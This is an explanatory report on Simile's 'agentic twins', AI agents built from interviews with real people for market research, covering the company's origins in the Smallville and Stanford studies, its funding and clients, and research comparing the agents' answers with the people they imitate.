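# Simile's AI agents built from interviews with real people: construction, accuracy, consent and privacy

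## What does Simile say it is building?

Simile is a company in Palo Alto, California, that makes AI stand-ins for real people, which it calls "agentic twins", and sells businesses the right to question them. A firm that wants to know what shoppers think of a new product can ask the twins instead of the shoppers. Three computer scientists from Stanford University founded the company.

Belle Lin described the business in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, in an article titled "Can AI Replace Humans for Market Research?". On that account, Simile trains its agents on chat-style interviews with real people and supplements the interviews with data on how people behave and what they buy. Clients can then, in a phrase of the Journal's that Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by ‘the Sims’* quotes, "ask infinite questions of their AI people". Sri Narasimhan, an executive at the pharmacy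 chain CVS Health, told the Journal that this was much of the appeal: "There's no fatigue." Narasimhan had been asking the agents about medicine for pets, and came away with the finding that people do not consider giving it a chore. (An arm of CVS Health has invested in Simile, according to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026), so CVS is not a disinterested customer.)

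### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text to follow it. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, which sets billions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A prompt can be just a question, or it can include instructions and many pages of background. The same model will give very different answers to the same question when the background changes.

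Simile depends on a language model's ability to answer in character when its prompt contains a description of a person, a question, and an instruction to answer as that person would. Here, an "agent" is a language model set up to answer as one particular real person, called the source person, would. Much of the AI industry uses the word more broadly, for software that carries out tasks such as writing code or booking travel. The same model can serve for every agent, with a different prompt for each person.

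The other way to get information into a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples so that its weights change. This affects every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas a prompt affects only the response to that prompt.

Simile's partners and executives describe both methods. Marlar and Ritter explain prompting in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. The polling firm Gallup interviews members of its survey panel. To predict a person's response to a new question, the agent draws on the relevant parts of their interview and survey answers. Joon Sung Park, Simile's chief executive, said on *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that the company is also training its own model. The training data include a large collection of randomised controlled trials, which assign people to different conditions by chance and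 compare what they do. Park still uses other companies' leading models for tasks such as drafting a research plan.

A developer guide that Simile put online in 2025 describes three ways for clients to question an agent. They can give it a list of options to pick from, ask for a number within a range, or hold an open-ended chat. Clients can also sort agents into groups, and one agent can belong to several, so a student in Philadelphia can be grouped with both college students and Philadelphians. Gallup and Simile use the term "agent bank" for a collection of agents that a client can question together. A client can use the bank like a survey panel by putting the same question to every agent, and the spread of answers is supposed to approximate what a random sample of people would have said.

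### Real people, invented people and demographic profiles

Language models can be prompted to imitate anybody, including people who do not exist. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wrote a paragraph that gave an invented man, John Lin, a pharmacy, a wife who teaches at a college, a son studying music theory and a friend with whom to discuss local politics. Because there is no real John Lin to ask whether the model has his opinions right, the most anyone can say for an answer is that it sounds like him.

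A demographic agent starts from facts that a census or pollster collects, such as age, gender, race and political leaning. It is cheap to make because no one has to be interviewed. Sonya Huang, the host of the Sequoia podcast, asked Park why one couldn't just tell Claude that it is a 34-year-old woman in a big coastal city. One difficulty is that this description fits many women, who disagree with one another about most things, and the prompt contains no information to distinguish them.

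An agent based on a real person can draw on that person's own account. Researchers can also test its accuracy by asking the agent and the person the same question and comparing their answers. Most of the serious evidence about the method comes from these comparisons.

Simile's investors emphasize the difference between its agents and most "synthetic user" products. According to Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI*, those products begin with a demographic profile and have a general-purpose model play the part, whereas each of Simile's agents corresponds to one individual. The company once used the term "agent" more loosely. In its 2025 developer guide, agents "represent people or characters with unique traits and backgrounds", which would include fictional characters such as John Lin.

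Park answered Huang by describing what he calls the say-do gap. Language models learn mostly from what people have said online, and people do not always do what they say. Simile therefore collects data on behaviour and also asks people about their lives, including where they grew up and which decisions were hard. Park thinks these stories help a model infer a person's actions from their attitudes. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a life story is also something a person says, so collecting more of them does not necessarily close the gap. Testing whether it does requires comparing the agents' behaviour with what people actually do.

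### From Smallville to a $2 billion company

The idea came out of research on online communities. Park told Sequoia's host that in 2022 he and colleagues used an early language model, GPT-3, to fill an imaginary discussion forum with thousands of made-up members, so that a designer could see what might go wrong before opening a real one. Smallville followed in 2023, a small town drawn in the style of the video game The Sims, with 25 invented characters, including John Lin. At each step, a language model wrote a line about what a character was doing, and the game moved the character's figure on screen to match.

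The hard part was memory. A character's history soon outgrew what a prompt could hold, so the software kept a running list of everything each character had seen and done, and picked out a few entries whenever the model had to write something. It ranked the entries with a simple sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term ran from 0 to 1. Recency fell by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the software had last retrieved the entry. For importance, the language model scored each event out of ten as it happened, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking out a crush. Relevance measured how close an entry was in meaning to the current situation. The highest-scoring entries went into the prompt. Two or three times per game day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent entries, such as that a character named Klaus was dedicated to his research. The software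 added these conclusions and the day's plans to the list.

In the best-known Smallville run, Park and colleagues gave Isabella, who runs the café, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave her friend Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else. The characters spread the invitations through generated conversations, Maria invited Klaus, and five characters came to the café on time. The researchers compared their characters to animated Disney figures and disclaimed any genuine agency. They tested whether the behaviour was believable, and found slips even by that standard. The software sometimes missed relevant memories, the model embellished others, and the dialogue could be stiffly formal.

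Park recalls that social scientists got in touch first, wanting to run their experiments in simulation, and that large companies followed with questions about their markets. Both needed the answers real people would give, not just believable ones, so the next project was based on real people instead of invented characters. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, modelled 1,052 US adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer and then filled in surveys, which they answered again in a second round two weeks later. The researchers put this material into a model's prompt and compared the agents' answers with the participants' own. They first posted the work in November 2024 and followed it with a heavily revised version, under its present title, in late 2026. It is the fullest public test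 of the method, and this report calls it "the Stanford study".

Park says the early result persuaded him and two colleagues, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, that the method was ready for customers. He says the agents predicted people's behaviour "85 percent as accurately as people replicate their own". This figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so it doesn't mean the agents were right 85 per cent of the time. Liang and Bernstein had both been Park's advisers. Liang helped coin the term "foundation model" for a large model that others can adapt to many purposes, and Bernstein works on how people interact with computers.

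The Stanford study and Simile's product share these three people and much of their method, but not their data. Stanford holds the interviews, and the participants consented only to academic use. Park and colleagues state that neither the interviews nor the agents built from them have been or will be used commercially. Simile therefore had to start again with other people, and the study's accuracy figures do not measure anything Simile sells. News reports sometimes confuse the two. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026), for instance, credits Simile with two-hour interviews of 1,000 representative participants, but those interviews were done for the Stanford study. Three of the study's authors founded Simile, and a fourth, the sociologist Robb Willer, holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected its data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

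Simile spent 2025 out of public view and announced itself in February 2026 with $100 million in funding. The venture capital firm Index Ventures led the round, and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy also invested. Simile's announcement, *The Simulation Company*, says that the company has already built "the first AI simulation of society" and is now developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026), the first model took seven months to develop and drew on interviews with hundreds of people, transaction logs and text from scientific journals.

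A second round of $200 million followed on 30 July 2026, led by the investment firm Greenoaks at a valuation of $2 billion. Bain Capital Ventures, which invested in both rounds, says that Simile's revenue grew fivefold in the five months after launch and that its staff passed 50. The revenue growth is hard to interpret without a starting figure. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) names CVS, the consulting firm Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and Gallup as customers using the product at scale, although Gallup describes its work with Simile as research and validation. Competitors include Aaru, Artificial Societies and Helm.

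### What clients ask, and why they ask an agent

As with a polling firm, the client begins by saying which people it wants to understand. Simile then works with outside recruiters, including Gallup, to find such people and collect data from them. Park says Simile has perhaps 15 minutes with each person and trains an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible in that time. Simile turns the data into agents and loads them onto its platform, where the client can ask them about topics well outside the original interview. The number of agents is one factor in the price, and Park told the New York Times that larger panels cost more.

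Most clients start with concept testing, in which they show the agents a product idea or an advertising message and collect reactions. CVS planned to ask about store layouts and new product designs. Software companies can try out a change to an app's screens before customers see it. Other uses are less like a survey. Park says clients ask for agents that spend ten minutes with a product and then report on it, and that they "very routinely" ask for a rehearsal of an earnings call, the session in which executives take questions from financial analysts. Park told Bloomberg that in one such rehearsal the model correctly forecast eight of the ten questions, though this is the company's own account of a single call. Simile also says that companies use its agents to model the outcome of lawsuits and to test policy changes.

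Research with real customers is slow and expensive, and some people are very hard to reach. A software start-up that wants the opinions of executives at the largest corporations may never get them. Simile advertises access to "niche populations" for this reason. Park says clients now test five or ten ideas at most, and imagines them using agents to test a thousand ideas on a thousand groups at once. Agents also let a company make its mistakes in private, and CVS Health describes the agents as a rehearsal for its decisions.

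Huang was not entirely convinced. She asked why a company that wants to know whether a product will appeal should not run a thousand Facebook advertisements and count the clicks, which come from real people. Park replied that only certain groups respond to online experiments, whereas Simile recruits a representative set of people, and that advertisements do not measure knock-on effects. A carmaker may learn from its advertisements that people like its new electric model, but not how the launch affects the reputation of its petrol cars.

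The second half of that reply describes something companies do lack, though a simulation of a whole market is also much harder to check than a survey answer. The argument from volume is weaker than it looks, because the thousandth question to an agent costs almost nothing but adds no new information about the source person. When the interview and other data about that person don't cover a question, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about people in general. Marlar and Ritter plan to study this problem by measuring how far accuracy declines as questions move away from the topics of the interview. Meanwhile, they see agents as useful for testing survey questions and refining hypotheses before researchers go to real respondents, but they rule out using them for Gallup's published estimates.

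Simile's stated long-term goal is to model all eight billion people on earth. According to TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), Park said in February 2026 that the company modelled hundreds of thousands of people, that customers wanted millions, and that limits on data and computing still kept it from reaching eight billion. He also talks about simulating bank runs and the early signs of a failing democracy, and about single simulations that might cost $100 million to run.

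Interviewing eight billion people for 15 minutes each would take two billion hours. Unless Simile means to do this, it would have to build most of those agents from much less information than an interview provides. The less information an agent is built from, the closer it comes to the demographic profile that Simile's backers consider inferior. Records that companies already hold are one possible source. Park says clients have begun to ask what their own data could add, and gives the example of a company like CVS, with some 90 million customers. He says Simile is discussing with clients how to use such data "in a responsible and ethical way".

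## What does the model take from an interview, and when does more stop helping?

The researchers in the Stanford study tested their agents mainly on questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the source person's exactly. Accuracy rose from 60.4 per cent for demographic agents to 69.4 per cent for agents built from interviews. Park and colleagues identified two processes that explain a good part of this gain, but not all of it.

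### Retrieval and inference

The simpler process is retrieval. In a two-hour interview, people sometimes answer a survey question while talking about something else. For example, a participant asked about their health may say they are too ill to work, which also answers a question about whether they have a job. The researchers had already dropped 27 GSS questions that the interviewer asked in nearly the same words, so retrieval here means finding the answer in a reply to a different question.

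The other process is inference, in which the model combines what a person said with what it knows about the world. For example, the GSS asks people whether they have a supervisor at work. If a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably don't, because a full-time student is unlikely to have a job. Other inferences are less certain. One participant described themselves as very liberal on almost everything, which gives a model some basis for guessing their view of the death penalty. That guess hardly requires an interview, because the demographic agents are also given a person's political ideology.

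To measure how often either process was possible, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind the agents, read 200 of the transcripts. For each of the 150 remaining GSS questions, it judged whether the person had stated the answer, implied it, or done neither, and cited a passage as evidence. People had stated the answer to 10.5 per cent of the questions and implied the answer to another 31 per cent. Most of these questions were about facts or how people see themselves. People rarely volunteered the attitudes that the GSS asks about, and for 67 of the 150 questions, none of the 200 people had stated an answer.

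On the other 59 per cent of questions, which the transcript does not clearly answer, the interview agents still beat the demographic agents by five points. That adds about three points to their overall lead, or roughly a third of the interview's benefit. Park and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms remain to be found. Another possibility is that a transcript holds many hints that are each too weak to meet the "reasonable confidence" required for a label but together make one answer more likely.

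### How much of the interview does the model need?

Park and colleagues also conclude that an agent can benefit from much less than the full two-hour interview. They removed a random 80 per cent of the questions and answers from every transcript and ran the agents again. Accuracy fell from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so a fifth of the interview preserved about three-quarters of its advantage over demographics. On a personality questionnaire that the participants had also answered, the correlation between agents and people fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

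These small drops support the claim as far as transcripts go, but they don't show that a 24-minute interview would do as well. A random fifth of a long conversation still contains fragments about work, politics, health, money and religion, whereas an interview stopped after 24 minutes would have missed most of these. The Stanford interviewer followed a script with time limits. Going by those limits, it would have covered the person's life story, family and friends, and would just have started asking about their neighbourhood. Someone designing a 24-minute interview could pick the most useful question on each subject, and might well do better than a random fifth. The study did not test this, which matters because Simile's own interviews last about 15 minutes.

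The model seems to use what people say much more than how they say it. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed most of the person's own phrasing, accuracy was 68.7 per cent. The summaries kept 91 per cent of the interview's advantage.

Specific facts matter, though. In another test, the researchers reduced each transcript to 128 numbers representing its overall meaning and trained a conventional statistical classifier on them. Its accuracy was 61.6 per cent, no better than that of the same kind of classifier given five demographic facts. Having the model think for longer did not help. In a trial with 64 participants, accuracy was the same at medium effort as at maximum effort, which cost nearly four times as much.

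### Interviews compared with surveys

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an interview. Park and colleagues built a second set of agents from each person's survey answers, leaving out the answers they wanted to predict. These survey agents scored 69.3 per cent on the GSS, almost the same as the interview agents, but the two sets did better on different kinds of question. The table gives accuracy for four kinds of GSS question and how often the interview stated or implied the answer.

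| Kind of question (number of questions) | Stated or implied in interview | Interview agents | Survey agents | Agents with both | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting (67) | 26% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 24% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class (18) | 72% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
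| Facts and behaviours (35) | 70% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

Interview agents do better than survey agents on questions whose answers people tend to mention in interviews. They led by 4.6 points in the GSS's sections on background and work. The survey agents led by 3.2 points on gender, sexuality and family, and by 2.6 on confidence in institutions.

Survey agents have an advantage in predicting attitudes because their prompts include the person's answers to similar questions. For example, when an agent predicts whether its source person thinks sex before marriage is wrong, its prompt includes what that person said about sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. The GSS has many such related questions. A company asking about a new kind of pet medicine would get this help only if someone had already surveyed the same people about something similar.

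Agents with both the interview and the survey answers reached 72.8 per cent, over three points more than with either alone. Only about half of this gain comes from each source being stronger on different topics, since taking the better of the two for each row of the table would give an overall score of about 71 per cent. The combined agents beat both of the others even on questions where one source was already strong, which suggests that an interview and a survey can each supply part of the evidence for a single answer.

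The combined agents' 3.3-point lead over the interview agents may be slightly inflated. The survey answers in the combined agents' prompts came from the same round of the study as the answers they had to predict, so a passing mood or a habit of ticking the middle box could affect both. When Park and colleagues scored the agents against the answers people gave two weeks later, the lead shrank to 2.2 points.

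### Extra data that does not help

More information about a person does not always make an agent more accurate. Participants in the Stanford study also wrote a short paragraph introducing themselves. Agents built from these paragraphs scored 59.7 per cent, slightly below the demographic agents.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report similarly disappointing results. They did the work for Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of its own human panel and so has a commercial interest in finding that AI cannot replace human respondents. Their simulated respondents began as short profiles listing demographic traits and party. The researchers then added each person's turnout history and opinion of President Trump's tariffs, switched to a newer model, and told it to reason step by step. Predictions of how people would vote in the midterm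 elections improved, but predictions of Trump's approval rating got worse, and those on immigration stayed badly wrong.

A later, more elaborate version took demographic profiles from census records and estimated each person's political attitudes from about 15,000 survey interviews. Across 16 questions, its estimates of the percentage of people giving each answer were off by 6.6 points on average. The error was about two points for Trump's approval rating, but 12.8 for a question about awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error by only a tenth of a point. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Nudging the answers towards the model's direct estimate of the national result also helped, especially on difficult questions. The benefit from reasoning conflicts with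 the Stanford result on longer thinking, though the models and prompts were different.

Morris and colleagues did not test interviews. They never gave the model a person's own account of their life, and they mostly measured errors in population totals, which can be wrong for reasons unrelated to any individual. Their explanation for the failure is still useful. A normal statistical model learns from data how each fact about a person relates to the answer. A prompted language model has had no such training on the question at hand, so it may give a new fact too much weight or misread it. The Stanford results fit this explanation. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same GSS questions, its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, with no extra information about the person it was imitating.

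### Predicting a change of mind

The GSS measures what people think now. Companies often want to know how people would react if something changed, such as a price or a policy, and an agent could be good at predicting current opinions but poor at predicting reactions. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities.

Of the more than 120 people recruited for the study, 54 remained after quality checks. Each person rated their support for policies on healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing zoning from 1 to 10, and rated how much various reasons mattered to them. They then gave new ratings under changed conditions, such as surveillance footage being available for only two days and operators checking it only after a problem. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, in 8 to 20 questions and answers. The resulting test has 1,742 items, of which 356 concern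 a person's current beliefs and 1,386 concern their response to a new situation.

The best system was right 77.56 per cent of the time on current beliefs. The best score on new situations was 68.61 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When people took the test again two weeks later, they agreed with their earlier answers 84.84 and 85.66 per cent of the time, although these figures come from only 13 people.

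The two tasks are scored differently, so comparing their raw percentages can mislead. An item on current beliefs typically offers two options, and the model has to pick the right one. On new situations, a prediction counts as correct if it lands within two points on a ten-point scale, or within one on a five-point scale. Always giving the most common answer would score 65.77 per cent on current beliefs and 58.18 per cent on new situations. From that baseline, the best systems closed about 62 per cent of the gap to people's own consistency on current beliefs, but only 38 per cent on new situations. Several systems, including one that used the memory method from Smallville, barely beat the baseline on new situations.

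Li and colleagues varied how much of the interview transcript the models received, from five questions and answers up to all of them. With more of the transcript, accuracy on current beliefs rose by 5.2 points, although with so few participants even that could be chance. Accuracy on new situations never changed by more than one point in either direction. People tended to give their decisive reasons at a particular moment, often early, and then elaborate. Removing or moving those few answers hurt the predictions more than replacing later answers with unrelated text.

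The models' most common mistake was to predict that people's views would not change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a person's view would change, but 89 per cent of the time about the direction of a change. This may be because someone can explain at length that they worry about a policy's cost without knowing how large a saving would win them over.

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a person's interview on one policy and asked it about another. Its accuracy on current beliefs fell from 74.66 to 58.56 per cent, almost the same as with demographic facts alone. On new situations it fell from 63.11 to 44.64 per cent, close to random guessing. This looks much worse than the Stanford result, where interviews helped even on questions they did not clearly cover. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may generalize better from one subject to another. The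 interviews were also very different, since the Stanford interviewer asked about nearly every part of a person's life, while Li and colleagues used short conversations about a single policy.

Breadth therefore probably matters more than length. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth paying for if the aim was to predict how people exercise. With interviews as short as Simile's, how accurate the agents' answers are probably depends heavily on which questions the interviewer chooses.

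## Does an agent answer like its own person or like a type of person?

An agent can score well without capturing anything distinctive about its source person, because on many questions most people give the same answer. One GSS question asks whether a police officer may hit someone for being verbally abusive. In the first analysis by Park and colleagues, which used the older model GPT-4o, the agents matched 94 per cent of people's answers to it, as often as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. But the agents did not help identify the few who gave the unusual answer, since the correlation across people between the agents' answers and the real ones was about zero.

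Across all 150 GSS questions, predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. The demographic agents did barely better, at 60.4 per cent.

Researchers use two further tests to check whether an agent resembles its own person. An agent shows individuation if it agrees with its source person more often than with a generic agent, which is the same language model answering with no information about anyone. It shows stereotyping if it leans towards what demographics predict, agreeing with a demographic agent more often than with its source person. An agent can fail both tests and still be fairly accurate.

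### Agents built from 500 survey answers

The best-known evidence of failure comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), published in Science Advances in 2026. They built their agents, which they call digital twins, from survey answers rather than interviews. The answers came from Twin-2K-500, a public data set that Toubia, Gui and colleagues describe in *Database Report*. More than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions, which took nearly two and a half hours in total over four sessions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. Others measured cognitive ability, attitudes to money and risk, and responses to classic experiments on judgement. Peng and colleagues put all of a person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt.

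In an earlier test, these agents were right 72 per cent of the time on questions held back from the prompt. That is 88 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, close to the Stanford study's original figure of 85 per cent. The test had no demographic agents for comparison, so it could not show how much the 500 answers had contributed to the agents' accuracy.

Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

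accuracy = 1 − (distance between the agent's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent that answers 6 when its source person answers 5 scores 0.833. Even random answers score fairly well on this measure. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between their own scores and their agents' scores. This correlation is high when people with high scores have agents with high scores too.

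| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-odd survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full set of answers made the agents no more accurate than 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. It did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, a low figure that Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between people's height and intelligence.

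One measure can improve without the other because agents can get better at ranking people without getting closer to each person's answer. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic agents might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Agents with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. A company could use the second pair of agents to find out which customers are keenest, but they would be no better at estimating how keen a given customer is.

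The agents also failed both tests defined above. On average, their answers differed from the generic agent's by 17.5 per cent of the scale, from the demographic agents' by 13.2 per cent, and from their own source people's by 25.2 per cent. Some of that last difference is unavoidable because people's answers change from day to day, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

Besides insufficient individuation and stereotyping, Peng and colleagues describe three other distortions. One is representation bias. The agents were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The agents also had ideological biases. They trusted other people more than the people they were based on did, and they were more relaxed about technology, such as employers using algorithms to hire. The third distortion is hyper-rationality. The agents answered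 with more knowledge and better logic than real people do.

The weak correlation is partly due to the survey data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same survey answers and on up to 650 people's real responses to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore contain limited information about how people would respond in these studies, and no method is likely to get much more out of them. The agents' correlation was 0.20, equal to that of the statistical model trained on about 180 people, even though the agents were given nobody's responses to the new questions. That result is considerably better when judged against a practical ceiling of roughly 0.29 than against a perfect correlation of 1.

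### Office workers and new product ideas

Survey answers may contain too little detail about a person, and interviews might work better. *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) tested agents built from interviews on concept testing, the task that most of Simile's clients start with. Both researchers work at Adobe, which makes document software.

Fifty-one Americans who work with documents nearly every day recorded spoken answers to interview questions about how they work, what frustrates them and how they use AI. Each spoke for about 43 minutes on average. Within a day, they looked at four ideas for AI tools. One would answer questions about a set of documents, one would highlight key passages, one would turn documents into interactive audio, and one would carry out tasks it found in them. Participants rated each idea on six statements, using a seven-point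 scale, said from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend it, and explained their views aloud. Three days later, they gave their ratings and explanations again.

The agents ran on GPT-4o and used a memory system based on Smallville's. They exactly matched their source person's rating 30.0 per cent of the time. Agents given only basic facts about the person and their job did so 25.9 per cent of the time, and a generic agent 25.6 per cent. People repeated their own earlier rating only 44.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that many had no settled opinion of a product they had just heard of. With 51 participants, Wang and Siu could not establish that the interviews improved individual predictions.

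The interview agents did better as a group. Wang and Siu measured how far the agents' ratings would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the people's ratings. On the seven-point questions, the distance was 0.23 points for interview agents, 0.39 for agents given only basic facts and 1.06 for the generic agent, which answered 6 almost every time. The distance between the people's own two sessions was 0.18. The interview helped much less on the question about recommending the product, where the distance was 0.49 points for interview agents and 0.51 for agents given only basic facts.

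A bank of agents can match the spread of opinion in a group while getting the individuals wrong. Suppose ten workers love an idea and ten hate it. If ten of their agents give favourable answers and ten give unfavourable ones, the spread is the same, even if every favourable answer comes from an agent modelled on someone who hates the idea. Wang and Siu conclude that such agents could help a design team see which of several ideas is most promising overall, but not which workers would adopt it or why.

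Even as a group, the agents understated how many people rejected the audio tool. About 30 per cent of the participants did, including one who would not use it "in any circumstances at work", but only one agent was comparably negative. The other agents raised sensible concerns about accuracy and privacy and implied that they would accept the tool if the developers addressed them. A company could easily take those concerns as a list of improvements to make, when almost a third of its market did not want the product.

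### How the Stanford agents did on the same tests

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues applied Peng and colleagues' tests to their own agents. For each of 200 participants, they compared the agent's GSS answers with the participant's own and with a generic agent's.

The demographic agents failed, much as Peng and colleagues' had. They agreed with the generic agent 75 per cent of the time and with their source person only 61 per cent. Agents with both the interview and the survey answers passed, agreeing with the generic agent 64 per cent of the time and with their source person 73 per cent. Agents with only the interview or only the survey answers also passed, but by just three or four percentage points. Agents built from people's short self-written paragraphs did worst, agreeing with the generic agent 79 per cent of the time.

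When people answered the questions again two weeks later, their answers matched their original ones 80 per cent of the time and the generic agent's about 57 per cent of the time. The combined agents were still too close to the generic agent, matching it 64 per cent of the time, more often than the people themselves did. When a combined agent's answer differed from the generic agent's, it matched the source person's answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for demographic agents.

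The stereotyping test was closer. The combined agents agreed with their source person 73 per cent of the time and with the demographic agent 69 per cent, a lead of 3.6 points that is probably not due to chance. Agents built from the interview alone agreed slightly more with the demographic agent (72 per cent) than with the person (69 per cent). Agents built from the survey alone also agreed slightly more with the demographic agent. Some agreement with a stereotype is expected, because stereotypes are often right, but the participants' own later answers agreed with the demographic agent only 60 per cent of the time.

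This weakens the case for using interviews alone. Park and colleagues report this test for the combined agents in the paper's main text and for the interview-only agents in the supplement. They add there that interview agents lean towards the person by 1.5 points if one counts only answers that people gave both times. That adjustment is fair, since an agent can hardly be expected to match an answer its source person would soon change. Even so, an agent built only from an interview seems to fall about halfway between an individual and a type.

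Correlations across people show a clearer difference from Peng and colleagues' results. Measured this way, trait by trait, the Stanford study's interview agents had a correlation of 0.56 for personality, nearly three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found on their outcomes. The correlation for people repeating their own answers two weeks later was 0.86. The Stanford study's higher personality figure of 0.83 is not comparable with 0.197, because it measures whether an agent gets the pattern of one person's five traits right. That is a fairly easy test, on which demographic agents scored 0.73.

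### Richer data, newer models or familiar questions?

The Stanford agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any that Peng and colleagues or Wang and Siu used, but the evidence mostly suggests that this doesn't explain their better results. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Opus 5.5, GSS accuracy rose by about four points for every type of agent. The combined agents gained only 0.2 points more than the demographic ones, which could be chance. The better model therefore improved predictions for all agents without making personal data more valuable. Peng and colleagues also tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

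The amount of data doesn't explain the gap either. Peng and colleagues had almost two and a half hours of answers from each person, more than a Stanford interview provided. The Stanford agents most like theirs, which were built from surveys alone, narrowly passed the individuation test.

The studies do differ in how closely their data relate to the questions. The Stanford survey agents could draw on answers to related GSS questions, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to infer opinions on hiring algorithms or Netflix habits from personality and reasoning tests. Conventional statistical models, which involve no language model, also gained much more from the personal data in the Stanford study. On the GSS, adding a person's other survey answers to demographic facts raised a classifier's accuracy from 62.1 to 72.6 per cent. On Peng and colleagues' outcomes, adding the 500 answers to the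 demographics barely changed a similar model's accuracy.

Familiarity may help in another way. The GSS has run since 1972 and its results are public, so language models have probably learned much about which of its answers go together. Peng and colleagues saw signs of such learning in experiments on the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Their agents showed a strong effect in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one.

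The Adobe result is harder to explain. An old model cannot be the whole reason, because interviews did help GPT-4o on the GSS. But Wang and Siu's agents retrieved only the passages that seemed most relevant to each question, whereas the Stanford agents had the full transcript. A sample of 51 people is also too small to reveal a modest benefit. Wang and Siu treat the gap as early evidence that accuracy depends on the task, the questions and the interview. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that an interview about one policy hardly helped with another.

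Relevance is the explanation that best fits all of these studies. If it is right, the Stanford result on individuation should hold for questions close to what people have already talked about and weaken for questions about products nobody has seen. Much of what companies want to ask is about such products. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can test this explanation by putting the same questions to a 2026 model.

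### Which people do agents predict less well?

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Park and colleagues measured the gap in GSS accuracy between the group the agents predicted best and the group they predicted worst. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, and its last column gives the same gap for people's agreement with their own answers two weeks later.

| Groups compared | Demographic agents | Interview agents | Survey agents | Agents with both | People themselves |
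|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Personal data narrowed the gaps in accuracy between people of different education, income and politics, although the interview alone made no reliable difference to the political gap. A better model also seems to have helped. In the first analysis, which used GPT-4o, demographic agents were right 63 per cent of the time for extremely liberal people and 49 per cent for conservatives, a 14-point gap.

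By contrast, the gap between white, Black and other participants was twice as large for interview agents as for demographic agents, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap can grow even when the agents improve for every group, if they improve more for some than for others, so this does not mean that the interviews made the agents worse for anyone. The gap by religious attendance also grew, though Park and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Gender made almost no difference to any of the agents.

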